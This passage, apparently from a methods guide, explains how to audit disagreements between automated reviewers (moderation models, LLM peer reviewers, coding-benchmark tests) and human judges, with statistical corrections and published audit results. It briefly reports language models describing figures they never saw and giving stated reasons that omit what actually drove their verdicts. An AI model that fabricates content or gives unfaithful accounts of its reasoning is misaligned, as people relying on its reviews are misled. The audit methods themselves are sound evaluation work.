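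These biases don't appear in every grader or every task, so a published bias is a good reason to test a particular machine but doesn't show that the machine has it. Leysen and colleagues also cite an analysis of real peer reviews in which AI-assisted reviewers seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers until the researchers accounted for the papers' quality. Some studies have found that models give higher ratings to papers from prestigious institutions, but Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two models and found no such effect. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, gave average scores of 7.43 with no authors named, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones.

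### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

Deleting parts of an item shows which of them the verdict depends on. Suppose the machine flags "Lovely house. Shame if something happened to it. See you Sunday." The investigator reruns the machine on the message three times, deleting a different sentence each time. If the flag disappears only when the second sentence is deleted, the verdict depends on that sentence. If no single deletion removes the flag, two sentences may each be enough to trigger it, so the investigator also deletes them in pairs.

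The same method can identify the cause of a false alarm. If the machine flags "this exam is going to kill me" but clears "this exam is going to wear me out", it may be reacting to the word "kill". The investigator then tests that explanation on new posts. If the machine flags 35 of 100 harmless posts that use "kill" figuratively, but only 4 of the same posts when another verb replaces it, the developers have a specific fault to fix.

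Deleting text also makes an item shorter and may make it less coherent, so the test needs a control. Guo deleted the statements of limitations from 21 papers and, for comparison, background text of about the same length. Removing the limitations instead of the background lowered the papers' estimated percentile rank by an average of 1.1 points for two GPT models and 1.4 for Opus 5.5, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Recent Claude models had listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in at least half of their reviews, but this reporting seems to have had little effect on the ratings.

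Removing evidence can also reveal comments that have no basis. Alharbi gave two models some papers with their figures and some without. Half of the reviews written without the figures still described them. Both models were open-weight and well behind the current frontier, so the rate may be much lower for newer ones, but the test works on any model.

### Why stated reasons are only a lead

Many graders give a reason with each verdict, but that reason may not be what produced the verdict. Reading it is therefore not enough to establish whether the machine was right or wrong.

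Guo removed every score and recommendation from the models' reviews and asked the same models to rate the papers from the remaining criticism. In its original reviews, Opus 4.6 had put 82% of 22 papers on the "accept" side. It put 36% there when it saw only its own criticism, and 64% when it also saw the papers. Some of the original verdicts therefore seem to have depended on things the written criticism left out.

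Leysen and colleagues cite a more direct example, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). Models in that study preferred answers labelled as written by a human or expert to those labelled as written by a language model, but their explanations for their choices didn't mention the labels.

A reason can also be true without justifying the verdict. Guo's study used a model to check the weaknesses that two versions of Opus had raised about 30 papers. The model found that the papers' text supported 83% of one version's points and 87% of the other's, yet the two versions usually differed greatly in how many papers they would accept. On one award-winning paper, four models pointed out the same discrepancy but gave ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4.

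The investigator can use the machine's stated reason to choose the next test. If the machine's explanation for flagging a post cites "see you Sunday", the investigator deletes those words and has the machine review the post again. If the machine still flags the post, the phrase was not necessary for the verdict.

### Planting a known error

Planted errors test a machine as seeded cases test a person, but the investigator can also show the machine the same item with and without the error. For the platform, a pair might be "I'll be outside your office at six with your birthday cake" and "I'll be outside your office at six with a baseball bat".

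| Cake version | Bat version | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Flagged | The machine responds to the difference that matters |
| Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to something in both versions, such as waiting outside an office |
| Cleared | Cleared | It overlooks the bat, or its cut-off is too high |
| Flagged | Cleared | Noise, or a serious misreading |

The machine's score helps explain the third result. If the bat raises the score from 0.10 to 0.45 and the cut-off is 0.50, the machine detected the bat and the cut-off is the problem. If the score stays at 0.10, lowering the cut-off won't help.

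In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and ranged from subtle to blatant. They used one clean copy and three altered copies of each paper to measure false alarms as well as misses. When asked in one sentence to referee the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%.

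Some of these misses came from the instructions. A much longer prompt with detailed checks raised Gemini's rate to 37% and Claude's to 53%, but left GPT-5.5 at 61%. With the same prompt, letting Claude run code and look things up raised its detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. The researchers' own system had the highest overall rate in astrophysics, 71%, partly because it always retrieved the cited papers. An investigator should try better instructions and tools before concluding that a model can't do the task.

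Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and checked that each was detectable from evidence elsewhere in the paper. The two older models found 12.1% of them. An instruction to cross-check claims against the results and figures raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model found any errors that reversed the direction of a trend, which suggests a more specific weakness than the low overall rate does.

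A review detects an error only if it identifies the flaw itself, so a harsh verdict isn't enough. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for all of them, and another did so for only 17.5%. When each article contained one planted flaw, detection ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

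A review can mention the right detail by coincidence. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports that 6–14% of reviews of clean papers quoted a number that the researchers had planned to plant in the altered version. If reviews point to the supposed error in 60% of altered copies and 10% of clean ones, a better estimate of the real detection rate is (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 56%. This assumes that coincidences are equally likely in both kinds of copy.

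The planted errors need checking too, because missing a change that experts don't consider an error shouldn't count against the machine. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers compared original and altered experiment designs without knowing which was which, and chose the sounder one. They learned what the flaw was only after choosing, and then judged whether it was fair.

These detection rates also don't show that people would do better, since none of the three planted-error studies gave human referees the same altered papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The platform needs to test both the machine and the moderator on the same planted threats before deciding whether one should replace the other.

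### When several models agree

Asking two more models about a disputed post is a good test of whether the first was wrong only if the models make different mistakes. In the running example, the person flagged 56 posts that the model cleared, and 8 of them are threats. Suppose two other models, each as accurate as the first, also clear one of these posts. If all three models' errors were independent, the chance that the post is a threat would fall from 14% to less than 0.1%. But if all three fail to recognise the same slang, the other two might both clear 6 of the 8 threats and 46 of the 48 harmless posts, and the chance would fall only to 12%.

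In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even the models' combined reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

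A standard formula shows why adding models helps so little. If the errors of *n* equally accurate reviewers all have correlation *r* with one another, their average score is as precise as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. If *r* is between 0.24 and 0.33, eight reviewers are equivalent to between 2.4 and 3.0 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to no more than about three or four. This is only a rough guide to Mueller's result, because people's errors aren't fully independent either.

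The models moved closer together when they read one another's reviews, but their shared errors remained. None of six remedies, including more varied models and prompts that discouraged conformity, both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a further test in which nine AI adjudicators decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The comparison uses human judgement as the standard, so the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models found.

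Models can share habits as well as gaps. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), nearly all the models drew more than half of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers in earlier years. When several models object to the same appendix, their agreement may reflect a shared habit rather than a weakness in the paper.

Researchers disagree about why models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) attributes most joint failure to hard questions. Across 27,842 items, agreement between models was substantial, but the typical correlation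 disappeared once the analysis adjusted for each item's difficulty.

That adjustment may hide the problem an investigator cares about. These methods estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model misses the same slang, posts containing it count as difficult, even though people may find them easy. Whether or not people do, several models clearing such a post adds little evidence that it is harmless. The cause of the shared error matters more when choosing a remedy, because buying a model from another company won't help if all the models lack the same information.

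Planted threats can show how much a second model adds. Suppose two models each miss 40 of 200 planted threats. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 8 of the same threats. If both miss 30 of the same threats, the second model catches only 10 of the 40 that the first missed. A moderator who catches 25 of those 40 would be a more useful check, even if the moderator catches fewer of the 200 overall.

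People can lose this advantage if they rely on the same models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) found that the overlap between criticisms in different ICLR reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged pairs. Before treating a moderator's agreement with the machine as independent confirmation, the investigator should find out whether the moderator consulted a language model.

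## Allowing for errors by the adjudicators

Even experts with authority over the rule get some cases wrong, as Grossman and Cormack found when they rechecked the senior lawyers' rulings in TREC 2009. An investigator who knows roughly how often the adjudicators err can adjust the totals to account for those errors, but can't correct the individual rulings this way.

### Correcting for a known error rate

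Suppose a share *p* of the posts are threats. The adjudicator misses a share *m* of the threats and raises a false alarm on a share *a* of the harmless posts. The share of posts that the adjudicator calls threats is then

observed share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Solving for *p* gives

true share = (observed share − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

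In the running example, suppose the adjudicator misses 10% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless posts, and that the two reviewers shared 30 misses:

| Posts reviewed | Real threats | Threats missed | Harmless posts called threats | Total called threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 331 that only the machine flagged | 38 | 4 | 3 | 37 |
| 1,000 sampled from the 9,460 that both cleared | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

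The adjudicator's mistakes nearly cancel out among the posts that only the machine flagged, but most of the threats the adjudicator reports among the posts that both reviewers cleared are false alarms. Scaling those reports up to all the posts that both reviewers cleared gives an estimate of about 120 shared misses instead of 30. That alone would lower the machine's estimated sensitivity from 83% to about 60%.

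The formula gives the right answer here, (0.0128 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.32%, or 30 posts. But it needs a very accurate false-alarm rate. If the investigator believed the rate was 1.2%, the estimate would fall to about 9 posts. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 points would take roughly 9,500 harmless control posts, about as many posts as there are in the cell. Having a second adjudicator recheck the 13 supposed threats would take far less work.

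### Why small control sets are a problem

Guo applied the correction to the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from collections other than ImageNet. A volunteer judged the labels of 200 of those images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer reached a decision on 143 and called 58 of the labels wrong, or 41%. The volunteer also judged 30 control images whose labels were known to be right or wrong, and decided 29 of them. The volunteer missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels (29%) and never called a right one wrong. The corrected share is therefore

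(0.406 − 0) / (1 − 0 − 0.286) = 0.57

So the estimate rises from 41% to 57%, but its 95% interval runs from 40% to 90%. The estimate would have been 52% if the volunteer had missed 3 of the 14 wrong labels, and 63% if they had missed 5. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from those 14 images, according to the variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Adding controls would therefore have reduced the uncertainty much more than judging more of ImageNet-Hard.

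The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms on 15 correctly labelled controls, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%, which would lower the estimate to 42%.

The problem is worse for subgroups. For images from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the volunteer judged 66% of the labels to be wrong, and the correction raised that to 92%. One more miss among the controls would have raised it to an impossible 102%. In addition, the controls came from ImageNet, and people may miss more or fewer wrong labels on ObjectNet's photographs.

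Guo's work with two AI judges shows that error rates measured on one set of images don't always apply to another. The judges assessed images of which 32.4% had wrong labels. When Guo corrected their verdicts with error rates measured on a random set of images, the estimate was right. Error rates from two sets of images that classifiers had failed on gave estimates of 5.8% and 14.1%.

The correction becomes useless when the adjudicator can barely tell right from wrong. Its denominator, 1 − *a* − *m*, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one (*Youden's J*), which is 1 for a perfect adjudicator and 0 for one who guesses. On ImageNet-A, the AI judges caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found, so the denominator was 0.06. The corrected estimate was 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, although the volunteer had called only 10% of the labels wrong. *Catching One in Five*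 (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged no defects in one batch of conversations with transaction agents. Human review had confirmed 23 defects, but the formula can't give a figure above zero when the judge flags nothing.

Using one set of error rates for two groups can even reverse a comparison between them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when the same error rates were used for both models, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. An adjudicator on the platform could similarly be better at judging posts that only the machine flagged than posts that only the moderator flagged. The investigator should seed known cases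 of both kinds and calculate separate error rates.

The number of controls needed depends on the adjudicator. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that answers "yes" for 30% of items. Even with an unlimited number of judged items, an interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 controls. They recommend running a small pilot first, then adding controls of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In the ImageNet-Hard audit, that would have meant adding more controls with wrong labels.

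### Estimating error rates without reference answers

When no controls with known answers are available, *latent class models* treat the truth as a hidden variable and estimate the base rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

With two reviewers and one batch of posts, this can't work, because the table of verdicts gives only three independent numbers for five unknowns. The *Hui–Walter model* solves this by adding a second batch with a different base rate. Suppose the platform has one queue of posts from a gardening forum and another of posts that users have reported. The investigator counts the four combinations of verdicts in each queue, which gives six independent numbers for six unknowns: the two base rates, plus the sensitivity and specificity of each reviewer.

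Each count depends on the unknowns in a known way. For example, the share of posts in a queue that both reviewers flag should be

*p* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

where *p* is the queue's base rate, and Se and Sp are each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The first term covers threats that both catch, and the second covers harmless posts on which both raise a false alarm. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all of the counts.

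More reviewers also help. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, *R* reviewers need at least *R*/(2^(*R*−1) − 1) populations:

| Reviewers | Populations | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions behind the Hui–Walter model. The two populations must have different base rates, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true answer, as the two reviewers' errors are in the running example.

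The first two assumptions conflict when one of the reviewers is a person. A moderator may well have lower sensitivity in the gardening queue than in the queue of reported posts because of the low-prevalence effect. The model allows only one sensitivity for the moderator, so it would attribute the difference to something else.

It also needs a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that 50,000 samples would measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points.

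For three or more reviewers, a common choice is the *Dawid–Skene model*, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979. With yes-or-no verdicts, it works like this:

1. Start with a rough guess at which posts are threats, such as the majority vote.
2. Use that guess to estimate the base rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each post is a threat.
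4. Estimate the base rate and accuracies again, counting each post as partly a threat and partly harmless according to its probability. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the platform adds a second model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and both models flag a post that the moderator clears. With a base rate of 2%, the chance that a post is a threat and gets these verdicts is 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.00342. The chance that it is harmless and gets them is 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.00059. The probability that the post is a threat is therefore 0.00342 / (0.00342 + 0.00059), or 85%. In the next round, the post counts as 0.85 of a threat and 0.15 of a harmless post, which adds 0.85 of a miss to the moderator's record. A reviewer who often disagrees with the others gradually loses influence, which improves on a simple majority vote if the others are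 right.

### How shared errors mislead these models

Alonzo and Pepe show what happens when reviewers make the same errors. In one example, 500 of 1,000 patients are infected. Three tests give no false positives and each detects 80% of infections, but all three miss the same 100 patients. As a result, 400 patients test positive on all three tests and the other 600 test negative on all three.

Even if the Dawid–Skene procedure starts from the correct values, it moves away from them. Of the 600 patients with three negative results, 100 are infected, or 17%. But the model assumes that the tests err independently, so it calculates the chance of three simultaneous misses as 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 and puts these patients' probability of infection at 0.8%. Because this estimate leaves so few infections among them, the estimated sensitivity rises from 80% to 99% in one round and then to 100%. The final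 estimate is 400 infections, with no errors by any of the three tests.

If the machine, the moderator and a second model all fail to recognise the same slang, the procedure will classify threats that use it as harmless too.

Such a mistake can't be detected from the verdicts alone. In the example with 1,000 patients, a base rate of 40% with perfect tests fits the two patterns exactly. If the tests miss the same patients, so does a base rate of 50% with 80% sensitivity, or 60% with 67% sensitivity. The FDA's guidance warns that different models can fit the data equally well yet give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and recommends reporting the range of results from several models and sets of assumptions.

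With three reviewers and one population, the data provide only as many independent numbers as there are unknowns, so they can't be used to test whether the reviewers' errors are independent. A fourth reviewer allows some checks. Some models permit certain kinds of dependence, but they also need assumptions that the data can't confirm. Hawkins and colleagues call independence "a highly questionable assumption in most cases".

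*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* notes that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends latent class models for validating diagnostic tests, but warns that the results depend on the model chosen. The models are most believable when the reviewers work in very different ways. In the chlamydia study, the tests relied on antibodies, cell culture and DNA, so they were less likely to fail for the same reason, though all of them might miss a mild infection. The latent class estimate of the antibody test's sensitivity fell between the estimates from culture alone and from discrepant resolution. Two language models with similar training fit the independence assumption much less well.

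### Correcting machine verdicts with a small adjudicated sample

If an adjudicator has reviewed a random part of a large batch, the machine's verdicts on the rest can make the estimate more precise. This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a proportion, the formula is

estimate = adjudicated share + λ × (machine's flagging rate on the other posts − its flagging rate on the adjudicated posts)

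Setting λ to 0 would ignore the machine's predictions. The original method sets it to 1, and a later version, PPI++, sets it to the value that makes the estimate most precise.

Suppose the platform receives 100,000 new posts, and an adjudicator reviews a random 2,000 and finds 44 threats, or 2.2%. The machine flagged 5.3% of those 2,000 posts and 4.84% of the others, so the sample probably contains a slightly higher share of threats than the rest. With λ at 1, the estimate includes the full difference and is 2.2 + (4.84 − 5.3) = 1.74%. PPI++ would set λ to about 0.4, which gives 2.0%.

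Full weight is too much here because most of the machine's flags are false alarms. The variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) give a standard error of about 0.31 points with the adjudicated posts alone, 0.39 with the original method and 0.25 with PPI++. So when threats are rare, the original method can be less precise than ignoring the machine.

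Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective sample size:

effective sample = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of adjudicated items, *N* is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between the machine's verdicts and the adjudicator's. In this example ρ² is about 0.36, so 2,000 adjudicated posts combined with the machine's verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 3,100 adjudicated posts alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the machine's verdicts if ρ² is below 0.2.

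Arawjo also recommends randomly choosing the items that humans label and tuning the judge's prompt on different items. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the labelled items than it is elsewhere. The recommended minimum is 15 human labels for each condition being compared, and 30 or more is better. That may be enough when scores are spread across a scale, but if 2% of posts are threats, a random sample of 30 would contain none more than half the time.

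The correction is needed even when agreement is high. Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring two groups that did not really differ. On rating scales, tests on the uncorrected scores found false differences most often when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90. On yes-or-no verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time in one case, instead of the intended 5%. A judge can agree with people on nearly every item but slightly favour one group, and with enough items even a slight bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

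Prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues used both to estimate people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

However, Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is biased if the adjudicated items have a different base rate from the rest. Suppose the investigator uses an older collection in which 30% of posts are threats and the machine flags 30.6%. Subtracting the excess of 0.6 points from the 4.84% flagged in the live queue gives about 4.2%, more than twice the true base rate. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.0484 − 0.03) / 0.92 = 2.0%, because it uses the machine's sensitivity and specificity, which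 are the same in both sets of posts. If they differed, Rogan–Gladen would be biased too.

A sample that includes every dispute isn't a simple random sample, so it needs weights. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next, though newer versions relax this assumption.

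Prediction-powered inference also treats the adjudicator's verdicts as the truth. The adjudicator who misses 10% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless posts would call about 2.8% of posts threats, and the method would estimate that figure precisely. The investigator still has to correct the estimate for the adjudicator's errors.

### Cases the adjudicator can't decide

Leaving out undecided cases assumes that they resemble the decided ones, which is doubtful because they are usually harder. It is safer to count every undecided case first for one side and then for the other.

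Guo did this for the 57 ImageNet-Hard images that the volunteer couldn't decide. If all of those images' labels were right, 29% of the 200 labels would be wrong, and if all were wrong, 57% would be. For ImageNet-A, where 60 of 200 images were undecided, the range was 7% to 37%. These ranges don't account for sampling error or for wrong labels that the volunteer accepted as right. The FDA gives similar advice for medical tests that return unclear results. One option is to calculate performance twice, counting those results once as positive and once as negative.

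In the running example with 2 shared misses, suppose the adjudicator can't decide 40 of the 387 disputes because parts of the conversations are missing. Of the other 347, the person was right on 275 and the machine on 72. Even if the machine was right on all 40 undecided posts, the person's overall accuracy is 1.6 percentage points higher than the machine's. If the person was right on all 40, it is 2.4 points higher.

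The highest and lowest possible values for sensitivity come from treating the two kinds of dispute differently. Suppose only the machine flagged 30 of the undecided posts and only the person flagged the other 10. The machine's sensitivity is highest if its 30 are threats and the person's 10 are harmless, and lowest if the reverse is true. If the machine caught 33 threats and the person caught 7 among the decided disputes, the machine's sensitivity is between 91% and 96%. Counting all 40 undecided posts as threats and then all 40 as harmless would give a range of only 92% to 95%.

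If the platform requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, the machine meets the requirement no matter what the undecided posts turn out to be. If the platform requires 95%, the result depends on those posts, and the investigator has to recover the missing conversations or leave the question open.

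## What completed audits found

In published audits of disagreements between automated and human reviewers, the share that the machine got wrong ranges from about one in ten to nearly nine in ten. Few of these audits include all the steps described so far. Several covered only items that a machine had failed or flagged, and one counted every departure from the auditor's reading as a machine error. Readers therefore can't compare the figures without knowing how the auditors arrived at them.

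### Software tests that reject good programs

In coding benchmarks, the automated reviewer is a suite of tests. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, an AI model gets a description of a fault in a real open-source program and has to change the code to fix it. The model doesn't see the tests, and its change counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers checked each problem independently, and the 500 problems kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified.

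OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-verified every flaw they raised. The reviewers judged 82 problems (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The tests for 49 of these required details of the fix that the problem description didn't mention, and the tests for another 26 checked for extra features it didn't mention. The other 7 had various faults.

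One of the problems concerns pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python programs and was ignoring type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name causes an error before the first test runs. Another problem comes from a fix to the mathematics library SymPy that dealt with three faults at once. The tests check for all three, but the description covers only one, so models often fixed the fault described and still failed.

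All 82 problems had passed review by three engineers in 2024. One possible reason is that the tests look reasonable beside the official repair, and it takes some imagination to think of a different repair that the tests would reject.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 kept failing. Impossible problems nearly always end up in that group, so flaws of this kind are probably much rarer among the other 362, but nobody gave those the same review. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. Both percentages count flawed problems rather than wrongly rejected programs, because an attempt at a problem with unfair tests may also have contained a real mistake.

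A review of failures can't reveal undeserved passes, but OpenAI found signs of those too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. If the 82 flawed problems can't be solved without such knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%, compared with the 80.9% that the leading models had already reached.

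OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents built on Codex, the company's coding system, then investigated each flagged task several times by inspecting the code, running tests and studying failed attempts. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and 200 were judged broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the description, the tests and the official solution before consulting the filter's analysis. The engineers judged 249 broken.

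According to OpenAI, "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. "Flagged" presumably means the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken. If so, the engineers confirmed all 200 and added 49. The agents could read the surrounding code, which sometimes clarifies what the description leaves open, so they may have cleared some tasks that looked unfair to the engineers. But the largest difference was over tests that are too lenient and pass an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30).

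Models can pass some tasks that the engineers called broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks were either judged sound by the engineers or not reviewed, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they called broken. Lenient tests were the main fault in too few tasks to explain all of these passes, so models must also have guessed or remembered some unstated requirements, or some of the faults were minor.

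OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The estimate depends on the filter, because nobody fully reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks. If 5% of those are broken, the engineers' total rises from 249 (34% of the benchmark) to 271 (37%).

### Benchmark labels that models dispute

The same question arises when a language model contradicts a benchmark's answer key. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied whether the model JEV could replace GPT-6 Astra for some grading at a fraction of the cost. They scored both models against the labels of existing benchmarks, then checked whether the labels were right. Not all of those labels came from people, but they stand in for the human verdict here because they are the answers the models had to match.

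The check covered 990 items. Li and colleagues adjudicated all 163 on which at least one of the two models contradicted the label, plus 20 controls on which both matched it. A team member judged each of these items without seeing the label or either model's verdict, and with paired answers in shuffled order. The team member could use reference works, a calculator and code, but no AI assistant.

Two of the benchmarks gave nearly opposite results. JudgeBench asks which of two answers to a difficult question is correct, and HaluEval asks whether an answer is supported by the evidence supplied with it. The published counts break down like this:

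| | JudgeBench: JEV | JudgeBench: GPT-6 | HaluEval: JEV | HaluEval: GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 | 350 | 240 | 240 |
| Model contradicted the label | 75 | 24 | 30 | 32 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Label wrong | 1 | 2 | 24 | 28 |
| No clear answer | 14 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

JEV was wrong in 80% of its disputes with JudgeBench's labels and 17% of its disputes with HaluEval's. Most of the HaluEval disputes came from faulty labels, nearly all of which marked supported answers as unsupported. JudgeBench's labels were much more accurate, and its questions often require working through mathematics, code or logic, which JEV does poorly. GPT-6 made few clear mistakes on either benchmark. Most of its disputes with JudgeBench's labels had no clear answer, usually because the annotator found both responses acceptable or both unacceptable.

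Correcting the labels also changed which model scored higher on HaluEval. JEV's accuracy was 87.5% on the original labels and GPT-6's was 86.7%, but on the corrected labels JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. JEV gained less partly because it had matched the wrong label on four answers where GPT-6 had not.

The corrected scores assume that the labels were right wherever both models matched them. None of the 20 controls contradicted that, but only six came from HaluEval. Finding no label errors in six controls is compatible with an error rate as high as 39% among the 204 HaluEval answers on which both models matched the label. Such errors wouldn't change the gap between the two models, because the models agreed on all 204 answers.

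The adjudication itself is a bigger weakness. The plan called for two people, but a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, replaced the second. It disagreed with the human annotator on 39 items, and one of the paper's authors, who had already seen the preliminary overall results, decided those. The annotator and Claude agreed well on HaluEval (kappa 0.81) and JudgeBench (0.74), but their kappa was only 0.29 on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The RewardBench adjudication favoured GPT-6 in 17 of 29 disputes between the models and JEV in 5, but another annotator might have decided many of them differently.

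*Beyond human gold standards* used a narrower rule, rechecking human answers only where at least four language models disagreed with them. The models had classified 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials and extracted the number of patients. Two people had already reviewed each abstract, with adjudication where they differed. The study used the corrected answers as an improved standard. Several combinations of models were more than 95% accurate on the abstracts they decided, which made up at least 85% of the total. Like any recheck of disputes alone, this one would have missed mistakes that the people shared with most of the models.

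### Radiologists and diagnostic software

Osteogenesis imperfecta is a rare genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Repeated breaks leave the bones looking unusual, so new fractures are hard to recognise. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, collected 336 X-ray images of 48 children with the condition. Two senior children's radiologists, who had the clinical details and any earlier images, agreed on the location of 206 fractures. Seven other radiologists and a commercial AI tool then read the images without the clinical details or earlier images.

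In 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). In those 76 cases, the AI missed 52 fractures and raised 24 false alarms. In the ten cases where the AI was right, the radiologists raised seven false alarms and missed three fractures.

The 88% overstates how often an individual radiologist would be right when disagreeing with the AI, because an error counted against the radiologists only if at least five of them made it. On the same fracture-by-fracture count, the average radiologist made about 100 errors and the AI made 142. If they had no errors in common, the radiologist would be right in 142 of 242 disagreements, or 59%. If they shared 50 errors, the figure would be 92 of 142, or 65%. The majority rule also left out another 28 fractures that the AI missed, because fewer than five radiologists found them.

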